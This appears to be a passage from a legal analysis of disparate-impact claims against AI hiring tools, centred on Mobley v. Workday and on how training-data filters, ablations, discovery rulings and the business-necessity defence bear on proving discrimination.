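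Suppose a screening tool assesses 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. It recommends 300 of the white applicants (30%) and 250 of the Black applicants (25%).

1. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule.
2. The tool recommended 550 of the 2,000 applicants overall, or 27.5%. If it treated both groups alike, the gap between them would still vary by chance. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.02.
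3. The actual gap of 0.05 is about 2.5 standard errors. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. The applicant in this example therefore has reasonable statistical evidence, even though the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

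The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 25% | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 30% and 29.5% | 0.98 | 2.4 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, even a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant. Workday told Lin that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. In a dataset of that size, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so the parties would probably argue about whether the difference is large enough to matter.

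The parties may also disagree about which applicants to count. Workday argued that a group containing both qualified and unqualified people would distort the statistics. Lin replied that an applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim doesn't have to prove that she was qualified, but acknowledged that the mixture might make the disparity harder to prove at trial.

Even basic information may be missing. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could substitute for age. Race has no equally convenient substitute, and guessing it from names would add errors.

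Disabled applicants may not need group statistics. The screen-out rule in the Americans with Disabilities Act protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class. Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety do worse on the personality tests some employers required. An applicant who can show that her disability lowered her score enough to exclude her could have a claim, even if nobody knows how many other applicants were disabled. This is a considerable advantage because disabilities vary so much that very few applicants may have any one of them. She still has to show that the criterion screened her out, and tracing her low score to the training data would be just as difficult.

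### From the data to the decision

For a filter to cost someone an interview, several things have to happen in order:

1. The filter changes what the training data contains, for example by removing more text in African American English.
2. The missing text changes how the model assesses people, and the change survives post-training.
3. The change affects applicants' scores under the employer's own prompt and settings.
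4. The scores change whom the recruiter interviews.

Researchers have directly measured the first step in the causal chain, at least for public datasets, but they have not shown that an ordinary web filter changes a model's hiring decisions. The employer's prompt alone can create or remove a disparity, and if a recruiter ignores the model's scores, the data choice has no effect on who is hired.

Even if the causal chain is unbroken, the effect of a data choice can shrink along the way. Suppose a filter causes a tool to rate 27% of Black applicants as strong matches instead of 30%, and recruiters interview 40% of strong matches and 10% of everyone else. The filter then lowers the share of Black applicants who get an interview from 19% (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) to 18.1%, so a three-point difference in ratings becomes a 0.9-point difference in interviews. An expert would need about 15,000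 applicants in each of two groups to detect a gap of that size at two standard errors.

The law doesn't require the filter to be the only cause of the disparity. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court pointed out that an event can have several causes, each necessary for it to happen. By the same reasoning, an employer's prompt and a developer's data could both cause a disparity. But the applicant has to show that the practice she challenges made a difference to the disparity.

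How much evidence a plaintiff needs depends on the stage of the case. In Mobley v. Workday, Mobley needed only a plausible inference of causation to survive the motion to dismiss. Judge Lin drew that inference from the number and timing of his rejections and the alleged bias in the training data. She also relied on published research about biased algorithms and on a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned after it disadvantaged women. General research of this kind can help a claim survive a motion to dismiss but is unlikely to win it at trial, where the applicants will need evidence about Workday's own tools. Workday says that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

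Workday says the applicants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Using the employers without the feature as a control group is sensible, but most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the similarity is weak evidence of whether the feature widened the gap between older and younger applicants. A better test would compare the two groups' selection rates at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

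Researchers can also split a disparity into parts that come from different information in a résumé. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses 60,800 fictional résumés for five occupations, built from American population statistics so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with race and gender roughly as they do among real workers. It estimates how much of a model's scoring gap comes through education and experience, and how much through names and addresses. If four points of a six-point gap come through education and experience and two through names and addresses, an employer may be able to justify the four but will struggle to justify the two. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a tool with no overall gap may still be responding to names.

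This method shows much more about what a tool is doing than the four-fifths rule, which only detects a gap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify the information differently, and a court might not accept that every degree requirement is job related. The method also doesn't identify which training data caused the model to respond to names.

### What an ablation would prove

An ablation could connect the first three steps of the chain. The developer, or an expert with the same resources, would train one model with the filter and another without it, then put both through the same post-training. Both models would assess the same real applicants using the employer's prompt. The filter's effect on the disparity is the gap between groups in the first model's assessments minus the gap in the second's.

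Suppose the filtered model recommends 30% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, and the unfiltered model recommends 29% and 27%. The gap is five points with the filter and two without it, so the filter accounts for three of the five points and something else accounts for the other two. The disparity an applicant can rely on therefore depends on which practice she challenges, and is five points for the tool or three for the filter.

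One pair of models would not be enough, because random seeds also affect the results. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours to pretrain each of their models. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $50,000 per model, or $500,000 for five of each kind, before paying any experts. A class action with thousands of members might be able to afford this, but an individual applicant could not. A leading commercial model can take hundreds of times as much computation, and only its developer has the training data.

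The applicant could run the experiment on a small open model instead, but the developer would argue that the result doesn't carry over to its own, larger model. This objection is reasonable because the effects of data varied so much between models in earlier experiments. Even a perfect ablation would leave the last step of the causal chain unproven, since it measures what the tool recommends rather than what recruiters do.

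### Access to the evidence

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. This should help an applicant who knows nothing about how a tool works, but the applicants in *Mobley* have so far obtained much less than they wanted.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin noted that they had received a customer list from Workday in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers by mid-January. They also seemed to have left whole sets of documents unopened for months.

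Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling discovery, issued the main ruling on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her decisions on three kinds of evidence.

#### Customers' applicant data

The applicants wanted data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers, which they need to calculate selection rates. Beeler refused because a company must hand over only what it possesses or controls. Workday's contracts provide that each customer owns its data, and Favro explains in *AI Governance* that customers could ask a court to stop Workday from disclosing it. Lin then asked for a second look at whether Workday possesses the data, which is stored on its servers. According to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the answer in July was again no because the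 data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely enter.

The applicants can still subpoena the employers, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out. But some subpoenaed employers told the applicants to ask Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, so collecting records one employer at a time could be slow and expensive.

#### Bias tests

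Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the applicants asked for the data, code and results. Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant but held that attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted them to any regulator. Lin left this ruling in place on 24 June.

Privilege doesn't normally cover facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler relied on an earlier case that distinguished between raw data, which is not privileged, and a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it, which can be. The applicants argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had only mentioned that the tests exist and had not used their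 results to defend the case. If Workday argued in court that its tests found no bias, it would risk having to disclose them.

Favro suggests that companies might also claim privilege over training data if lawyers direct its selection. This seems doubtful for most curation, because developers choose training data to build a product, and Beeler's ruling depended on the tests having a legal purpose. The same reasoning should make a developer's own ablations available to the applicant if engineers ran them to decide which filter worked best. Those records could be the applicant's best evidence, although engineers usually measure how a filter affects a model's general ability and may never have tested its effect on hiring decisions.

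#### Workday's own workforce

The applicants did obtain the workforce demographic reports that Workday files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so Beeler considered the reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. But the reports are a poor substitute for applicant data, because they describe Workday's employees rather than the applicants its tools ranked low.

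#### Trade secrets

A developer can also object that its filters and data sources are trade secrets. This is a weaker protection than privilege, because a judge can order the developer to disclose them in confidence to only the other side's lawyers and experts. But the judge may find the request excessive, especially if the developer isn't a party to the case. California has passed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary is unlikely to reveal a filter's cut-off or how much text the filter removed.

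### An audit with less access

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, September 2025) proposes a way for claimants to obtain useful evidence without the model or most of its training data. The method is meant for the third step of the disparate-impact test. Training a less discriminatory alternative would prove that one exists, but few applicants can afford to do this. Cen and colleagues instead estimate whether a fairer model of the same size could perform equally well.

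They measure fairness by the gap in selection rates, which is 0.05 when a tool selects 30% of one group and 25% of another. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. If a tool gives a good candidate an 80% chance of being good, the penalty is -ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If it gives her a 20% chance, the penalty is about 1.61. For each gap in selection rates, a model of a given size has a lowest average penalty it can achieve. Plotting these values produces a curve called the Pareto frontier, and a model on the curve can't become fairer without making worse predictions.

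Finding the curve for a large model would normally mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper bound on the curve, which shows how it changes with the size of the model and the amount of data. The claimant would use it as follows:

1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data used to train it.
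2. Train a few small models, perhaps only seven, that strike different balances between fairness and performance.
3. Fit the formula to their results, and use it to predict the curve for a model as large as the contested one.
4. Compare the contested model with the curve. If its penalty is well above the curve at the same gap in selection rates, a fairer model with equal performance should be possible.

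The defendant would still have to supply the sample and the estimates. But this would reveal much less about how the model works than releasing a whole dataset would, and a judge may be more willing to order it.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only in simulations with synthetic data, where it worked even when some of their mathematical assumptions did not hold. An expert who relied on it in court would face questions about whether it also works for real résumés. The formula seems best suited to a tool trained on past hiring decisions, because a sample of that data includes applicants and outcomes, while a sample of web pages includes neither.

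The method also assumes that the applicant has already proved the disparity and its cause. A model could be far from the curve because of its web filter, its post-training or a poor choice of settings, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. To prove that a filter was the cause, she would need a similar shortcut for ablations, in which she would train small models with and without the filter, measure the gap in selection rates, and predict the difference for a large model. Nobody seems to have shown that this would work. Yahia and colleagues' mixed results from one-billion-parameter models suggest that such predictions could be unreliable.

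## Business necessity as a defence of a data choice

An applicant who proves that a developer's filter widened the gap between Black and white applicants can still lose, because the defendant can try to prove that the practice serves a sufficient need. The employer or developer has the burden of proof on this defence, so missing evidence now weakens its case instead of the applicant's.

### The defence in each area of law

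In employment cases, the defendant must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Courts have read these words both strictly and leniently, and *Griggs* offers some support for each reading. In that case, the Supreme Court called business necessity the "touchstone", but it also wrote that a requirement needs a "manifest relationship" to the job, which sounds easier to satisfy.

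*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) supports the strict reading. Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The state argued that guards need to be strong. The Court replied that the state had offered no evidence linking height and weight to strength, and that it could have tested strength directly. The Court added that a discriminatory practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance".

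The lenient reading comes from *Wards Cove*. The Court there asked only whether a practice serves the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" (Kim, 2017, *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*). Two years later, Congress declared that it was codifying the concepts in *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions had not been consistent, so the question remained unsettled. Under the Justice Department's 2026 reading, which is even more lenient, a practice need only be rational or helpful.

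How a court reads "business necessity" could decide a case about training data. A filter that makes a hiring tool slightly better at spotting good workers would probably pass the *Wards Cove* test. Under *Dothard*, the employer might have to show that it could not find safe and efficient workers without the filter.

Like Title VII, disability law uses the phrase "business necessity", but it also requires the employer to show that the applicant could not meet the standard with a reasonable accommodation.

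Age law is much easier on employers, who need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a city had given its newer police officers, who were mostly younger, proportionately larger pay rises to match salaries in nearby cities. The Supreme Court found this reasonable and did not require the city to show that it had no other way to compete. An employer could try the same defence for a tool that penalises slow career progress.

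The Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that a housing defendant may keep a policy if it proves that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. The interest doesn't have to relate to a particular job. A landlord's interest in tenants who pay the rent should qualify.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) calls the credit-law equivalent of business necessity a "business justification". A lender would normally offer evidence that the challenged practice helps to predict repayment. Even if the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports disparate-impact claims, mortgage applicants can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers the terms of housing-related credit.

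### Validation

Employers usually prove that a test is job related by validating it, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The federal guidelines of 1978 recognise three methods. Criterion validation compares people's test scores with how well they do the job. Content validation shows that the test is a fair sample of the work. Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait, such as leadership, that the job requires.

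King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, describe a typical content-validity case, *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990). Applicants to the fire service had to drag a 100-pound bag 70 feet and lift weights overhead. Women argued that the city should have tested stamina too. The appeals court accepted that this would have made a better examination, but a valid test doesn't have to be the best one available, and the court upheld the city's examination because each event represented a firefighting task.

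Content validation suits a language model poorly, since ranking résumés is not a sample of anything the applicants would do at work. An employer would more likely use criterion validation:

1. Analyse the job to identify its important duties.
2. Use the tool to score a group of applicants or current workers.
3. Measure how well these people perform the duties.
4. Calculate the correlation between scores and performance, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly.

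The guidelines generally accept a correlation between scores and performance that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For n workers, the correlation has to exceed roughly 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 workers but only 0.02 for 10,000. At a correlation of 0.02, the scores account for 0.04% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation). An employer with enough data could therefore validate an almost useless tool. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (Scherer, King and Mrkonich, 2019) proposes replacing significance tests with a more flexible test of reasonableness, and judging validity by the essential and important functions of the job.

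A general benchmark score is no substitute for validation. MMLU, for example, measures the share of exam questions in 57 subjects that a model answers correctly. It contains no data on job applicants or anyone's performance at work, so a model could score well on the law and virology questions and still be bad at choosing nurses.

Even a proper validation study may not justify using a test on different people or for different jobs. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court rejected a company's study partly because it had examined experienced white workers, mostly in higher-level jobs, while the tests were for new applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white. A rejected nurse could raise the same objection to a hiring tool that its vendor had validated on software engineers.

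### When prediction is enough

Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that case law and the guidelines justify a practice if its outcomes predict future employment outcomes. Data mining, in which a program searches large datasets for patterns, is designed to find such correlations. A tool trained to predict who will perform well therefore already meets much of what the defence requires. The defence could succeed even though the tool may predict well partly because past discrimination affected who got training and promotion.

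Kim agrees and argues that this problem makes the usual test meaningless. If "job related" means only "correlated with something about the job", every data-mining tool is job related by definition. She cites a finding that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. Conscientious people may do both, or the link may be a coincidence, and an employer can't tell which from the correlation alone.

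Kim would require the employer to prove that its model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful. A model is statistically valid if no errors or gaps in the data, or faults in how it was built, bias its results. It is substantively meaningful if people can examine what it measures and debate whether that is a fair basis for choosing workers. An employer that can't explain what drives the model's scores could not justify a disparity just by showing that the scores predict performance.

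Kim's standard would solve the problem of circularity, but it goes beyond current law. The guidelines accept criterion validation without an explanation of why a test works. The standard would also be very hard for language models to meet, because nobody can fully explain how they reach a score. Employers might have to stop using them wherever they produce a significant disparity. That may be the right result, but a court would need to base it on the words "job related" and "business necessity".

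Both sides of this argument had in mind tools trained on workers' records. A general-purpose language model is instead trained mainly to predict text and then to answer as an assistant. That training does not guarantee that its rankings correlate with performance as a nurse. An employer that uses such a model off the shelf therefore cannot rely on the built-in defence that worried Barocas and Selbst, and has to do the validation study.

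### Whose purpose counts

A developer chooses training data so that its model will be knowledgeable, cheap to train and safe to release, but the business necessity defence depends on what a particular employer or landlord needs. In *Griggs*, the same company set the diploma requirement and ran the power station, so it could at least try to explain how the requirement helped it run the station. With a data filter, the knowledge needed for such an explanation is split between the employer, who knows the job, and the developer, who knows the reason for the filter.

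If a court treats the finished tool as the practice, this mismatch mostly disappears. The employer has to validate the tool by showing that it picks good nurses, and the developer's reasons for adding a filter, good or bad, don't matter.

If the court treats the filter as the practice, the defendant has to show that the filter itself is related to the job, which it could do by combining an ablation with a validation study. Suppose scores from the model trained on filtered text correlate at 0.30 with nurses' performance, and scores from an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text correlate at 0.29. The tool is useful, but the filter adds almost nothing. A strict court would probably reject the defence, and even a lenient one might question whether the improvement is significant. No developer appears to have published an experiment like this.

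It is also unclear whose need counts when the applicant sues a vendor as the employer's agent. The employer's need seems the right one, since the agency theory in *Mobley* depends on the employer having delegated its hiring. If vendors could rely on their own needs, such as selling the same product to every customer, an employer could use a vendor to adopt a practice it could not have justified itself. Kim leaves aside whether vendors are liable, so her account doesn't resolve this.

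The mismatch is smaller in housing because a valid interest doesn't have to relate to a particular job. A company sued directly under the Fair Housing Act could argue that its own reasons for filtering are valid interests, but it would still have to prove that the filter was necessary to achieve them.

### Five justifications

A developer's reason for a data choice works as a defence only if the purpose behind it is legitimate, the choice achieves that purpose, and the purpose matters to the decision that harmed the applicant.

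#### Higher general capability

A more capable model is a legitimate aim, and there is good evidence that some filters help. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that quality filtering significantly improved performance on nearly all the tasks tested, even though it reduced the amount and variety of training text.

The difficulty is showing relevance to the job. A more capable model may well read résumés better, but it may also rely more consistently on a pattern that disadvantages a protected group. Bone and colleagues, for example, found that one stage of post-training improved how well applicants' skills were matched to jobs but worsened the age penalty. For an employer, that improvement is better evidence than a benchmark score, but it isn't evidence of how the chosen applicants would perform.

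#### Removing toxic or dangerous text

The evidence that filtering works is strong for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. A blocklist flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms. In some versions, a classifier then checked those documents and kept the harmless ones.

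The filtered models scored at about chance when judging answers to questions about dangerous biology without seeing the other options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

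Filtering toxic text is harder to defend. Longpre and colleagues found that it made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at most kinds of question answering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text on purpose. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the data. Without further intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity, models trained on some 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs a clear internal concept of toxicity before anyone can suppress it precisely.

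O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile these results. A model can learn a specialised fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing them works. Toxicity, by contrast, is a tendency that a model can pick up from many sources. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that complicates this explanation. The researchers removed a body of knowledge, such as medicine, and then trained models to refuse questions about it. Refusal training worked better when they had removed only the relevant tokens, but worse when they had removed whole documents. The filtering method can therefore matter as much as the choice of content to remove.

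Filtering virology or toxic text out of training data has little to do with hiring. An employer ranking accountants gains nothing from using a model that knows no virology, and a tool that only outputs scores is unlikely to show anyone offensive text. The best argument that filtering is relevant is that employers need fair assessments, and removing toxic text may also remove stereotypes, as Trhlik and colleagues found in small models. But the employer would have to prove that this was true of its own tool.

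#### Lower cost

Courts have accepted cost as a legitimate consideration. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), Black and Hispanic candidates wanted the county to return to an earlier method of selecting firefighters. King and Wang report that the appeals court refused partly because the new procedure was more cost-efficient, and the court considered cost-efficiency a "legitimate need". In that case the employer itself saved money, whereas a developer's savings help an employer only if they lead to lower prices.

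The main problem with this justification is that careful filtering can be cheap. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, a blocklist cleared more than 90% of documents without further review, and the classifier that checked the rest used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed for training. In the final phase of pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, but adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, saving almost half of the documents that would have been deleted. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $7,200 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it could afford only a word list, although filtering a dataset of many trillions of tokens would cost much more.

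#### Legal compliance

A developer may remove text because keeping it could infringe copyright or breach privacy law. If the law requires the removal, this is probably the most persuasive of the five justifications, since no business can be expected to break one law to comply with another. But American courts have not settled how far copyright law permits training on protected works, so removing them may reduce a developer's legal risk without being legally required. A state law would be a weaker excuse, because Title VII overrides state laws that require or permit an unlawful employment practice.

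The filter also has to target the legal problem. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails, models that check text for harm, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four pretraining filters in their audit. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama-Guard flagged as unsafe, 34.7% concerned intellectual property and 33.9% privacy. None of the four filters was designed to detect either. Llama-Guard's flags aren't legal rulings, but they suggest that a developer can't cite copyright to justify filtering with a list of sexual words or a toxicity classifier.

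#### A stated value

Some developers say that they choose data to make a model truth-seeking or fair. These are respectable aims, but good intentions have not been a defence since *Griggs*. The employer would need to define the value in terms of something the job requires. Truthfulness qualifies if it means that the model summarises résumés accurately, which the employer can test, but a general commitment to truth has little bearing on whether an applicant would make a good electrician.

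Data choices can also fail to promote the values behind them. Gururangan and colleagues found that their copy of GPT-3's quality filter didn't favour reliable news outlets, so it would be a poor way to make a model truthful. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to filtered training data, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to acquire. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and sometimes raised the models' scores on questions they were meant to fail. More targeted efforts can work, as Tice and colleagues showed with text about well-behaved AI. A developer that defends a data choice on grounds of fairness would need similar evidence that it makes decisions about applicants fairer.

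### A toxicity filter that removes dialect

The hardest case is a filter that does both good and harm, as toxicity filters can, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023). Suppose a developer filters its pretraining data with a toxicity classifier. The filter makes the model less likely to produce abuse, but it also removes a lot of harmless text in African American English. A warehouse company uses the model to rank applicants, and the model gives lower scores to people who write in the dialect. If an applicant proves that the filter caused part of the gap, the question is whether the company can defend the filter as a business necessity.

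The company's best argument is that the filter that makes its model safer also removes dialect text, so it can't have the safety without the loss. But removing harmless text by mistake does nothing for safety. *Not Safe for All* (2026) gives an idea of how common such mistakes can be. It tested filters that check requests to image generators, using requests in standard American English and equivalents in other dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless requests in standard English and 32.37% of those in African American Vernacular English. About half of the second figure is therefore due to dialect rather than content.

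Another filter in the same tests made the opposite error, missing more toxic requests when they were in dialect. These filters don't select training data, so the exact rates may differ for filters that do. But the tests show that over-flagging dialect is a fault of particular filters, not an unavoidable result of filtering for safety. Filters for training data also miss harmful text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, all four filters let through 2,948 sentences in which one guardrail found toxic content or harmful portrayals of groups.

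Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether a developer has to remove even genuinely toxic text. Their models were small, and their steering method is not standard in commercial products, so a developer could reasonably disagree. But the developer, as defendant, has the burden of proving business necessity, and conflicting studies may not be enough to prove it.

The defence also depends on the job. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), an appeals court upheld a written examination for personnel officers that tested, among other things, their use of standard English. Applicants had to write a job description and a memorandum, as personnel officers do at work. An employer filling a similar post could defend a tool that assesses how well people write standard English, but a warehouse company would struggle to. Both would have trouble defending a tool that misinterprets an applicant's account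 of her experience because its training data contained too little of her dialect.

Gillis and colleagues point out that balancing benefits against harms is part of consumer-protection law on unfair practices but largely absent from the disparate-impact test. A court applying that test would therefore have little basis for weighing safer models for millions of users against the harm to some applicants. Under Title VII, the company would have to show that the filter serves the warehouse job, and a reduction in abusive chatbot answers doesn't show that. The defence would have a better chance in a housing case against the developer itself, where preventing toxic output could count as a valid interest.

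Even then, the developer would have to explain why it needed to delete the text rather than label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) kept toxic text in the training data and labelled it as toxic.

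## Less discriminatory alternatives in filtering and weighting

A developer who labels toxic text instead of deleting it keeps more dialect in the training data, so a rejected job applicant might propose labelling as a less discriminatory alternative. Proposing an alternative is the third step of the disparate-impact test, and it matters only if the employer has proved business necessity.

### What the applicant has to prove

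Under Title VII, the applicant has to show that:

1. an alternative practice is available;
2. it would serve the employer's legitimate need;
3. it would have less disparate impact than the current practice;
4. the employer refuses to adopt it.

Courts require evidence, not speculation, that an alternative would reduce a disparity, though they disagree about how much evidence is needed, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the article introduced earlier. This is a serious obstacle for a claim about training data, because a filter that no developer has used has no results to look up. A fire department, by contrast, can look at how another city's examination worked out.

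The refusal requirement is also awkward, because an employer can hardly refuse to retrain a model it only rents. The applicant has a stronger argument if she proposes something the employer could obtain, such as a competing tool or a different setting. If the vendor is the employer's agent, as Judge Lin thought Workday might be, the applicant could argue that the vendor's refusal meets the requirement.

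The statute also does not specify how well the alternative must work. A strict reading requires it to be "equally effective", while a lenient one accepts "comparably effective", a phrase that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, used in 2023. Black and colleagues favour the lenient reading, but some lower courts have continued to require equal effectiveness. The Office of Legal Counsel would go further and require "particular evidence" of an equally effective alternative, and former EEOC leaders have criticised the opinion's evidentiary standards, Husch Blackwell reports.

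Courts can reject a less discriminatory alternative because of its cost, but there is no fixed limit on how much extra cost is acceptable. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, an early Title VII case, an appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. Housing policy has also been inconsistent. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", but in 2023 that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more.

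### The argument for a duty to search

The statute leaves it to the applicant to find the alternative. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense for algorithms. Their argument has five premises:

1. Many models can predict an outcome equally well while making different mistakes. This is model multiplicity.
2. Different mistakes produce different selection rates, so a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller one.
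3. Developers can find such alternatives with reasonable effort, because they already train and compare many versions of a model.
4. Applicants usually can't, because they lack the data, money and access.
5. A model isn't "necessary" if an equally accurate and less discriminatory one was available with reasonable effort.

They conclude that an employer defending a model at the second step should have to show that it searched reasonably for a less discriminatory one. At the third step, an applicant could still propose an alternative that the employer had missed.

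An invented example shows why the first two premises are plausible. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 25 of each are qualified. One model wrongly rejects ten qualified women and wrongly accepts ten unqualified men. It selects 35 men and 15 women, and is right about 80 of the 100 applicants. A second model wrongly rejects five qualified and wrongly accepts five unqualified applicants of each sex. It is also right about 80 applicants, but selects 25 men and 25 women.

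Black and colleagues support the third premise with the example of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. An independent monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings, and treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Several alternatives met this standard and had smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably inaccurate.

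The Upstart search succeeded even though the monitor explored only part of the development process. But it took most of two years even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. This supports the fourth premise quite strongly, since an applicant who sued would have less access and less cooperation.

The fifth premise is the most contestable. *Lorillard* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would do the job equally well with less racial impact. The 1978 federal guidelines told employers to look for alternatives when validating a test, and as late as 2006 an appeals court treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden in *EEOC v. Dial Corp*. But in 1991 Congress put alternatives in a separate clause and required the complaining party to demonstrate them. Employers can reasonably argue that a duty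 to search for alternatives would shift part of that burden to the employer.

No court had ruled on the proposed duty when Black and colleagues published their full article. The 1978 guidelines, one of the authorities they cite, may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026.

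If a court accepted the duty, it would have to decide how much searching for alternatives is reasonable. Black and colleagues suggest that firms should at least make changes that pay for themselves and follow practices that research has shown to work. They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger, and would not let a firm object that it had already spent money on the discriminatory model.

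### Proving that an alternative is better

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that good results on existing data can't prove that an applicant's alternative model is as accurate as the employer's and less discriminatory. They imagine a rule that selects exactly the people in the employer's old data who turned out to be good employees, and everyone in the data on later applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for hiring.

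No court would accept that rule, but a complex model can do something similar by memorising the data. Researchers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they did not use to build it. A court has no such data if the parties have already seen all of it. Measuring accuracy is also a problem because the employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them.

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected, on new applicants, to be at least as accurate as the employer's and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Comparing two models of the same type is fairly easy. But if the employer uses a simple formula and the applicant proposes a large neural network, the court has to judge whether the network's better results would hold for new applicants.

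This result means that an applicant can't prove a less discriminatory alternative exists with only its score on data the expert has already seen, though there may still be one. The applicant could avoid much of the problem by agreeing with the employer to set some records aside before either side's expert sees them.

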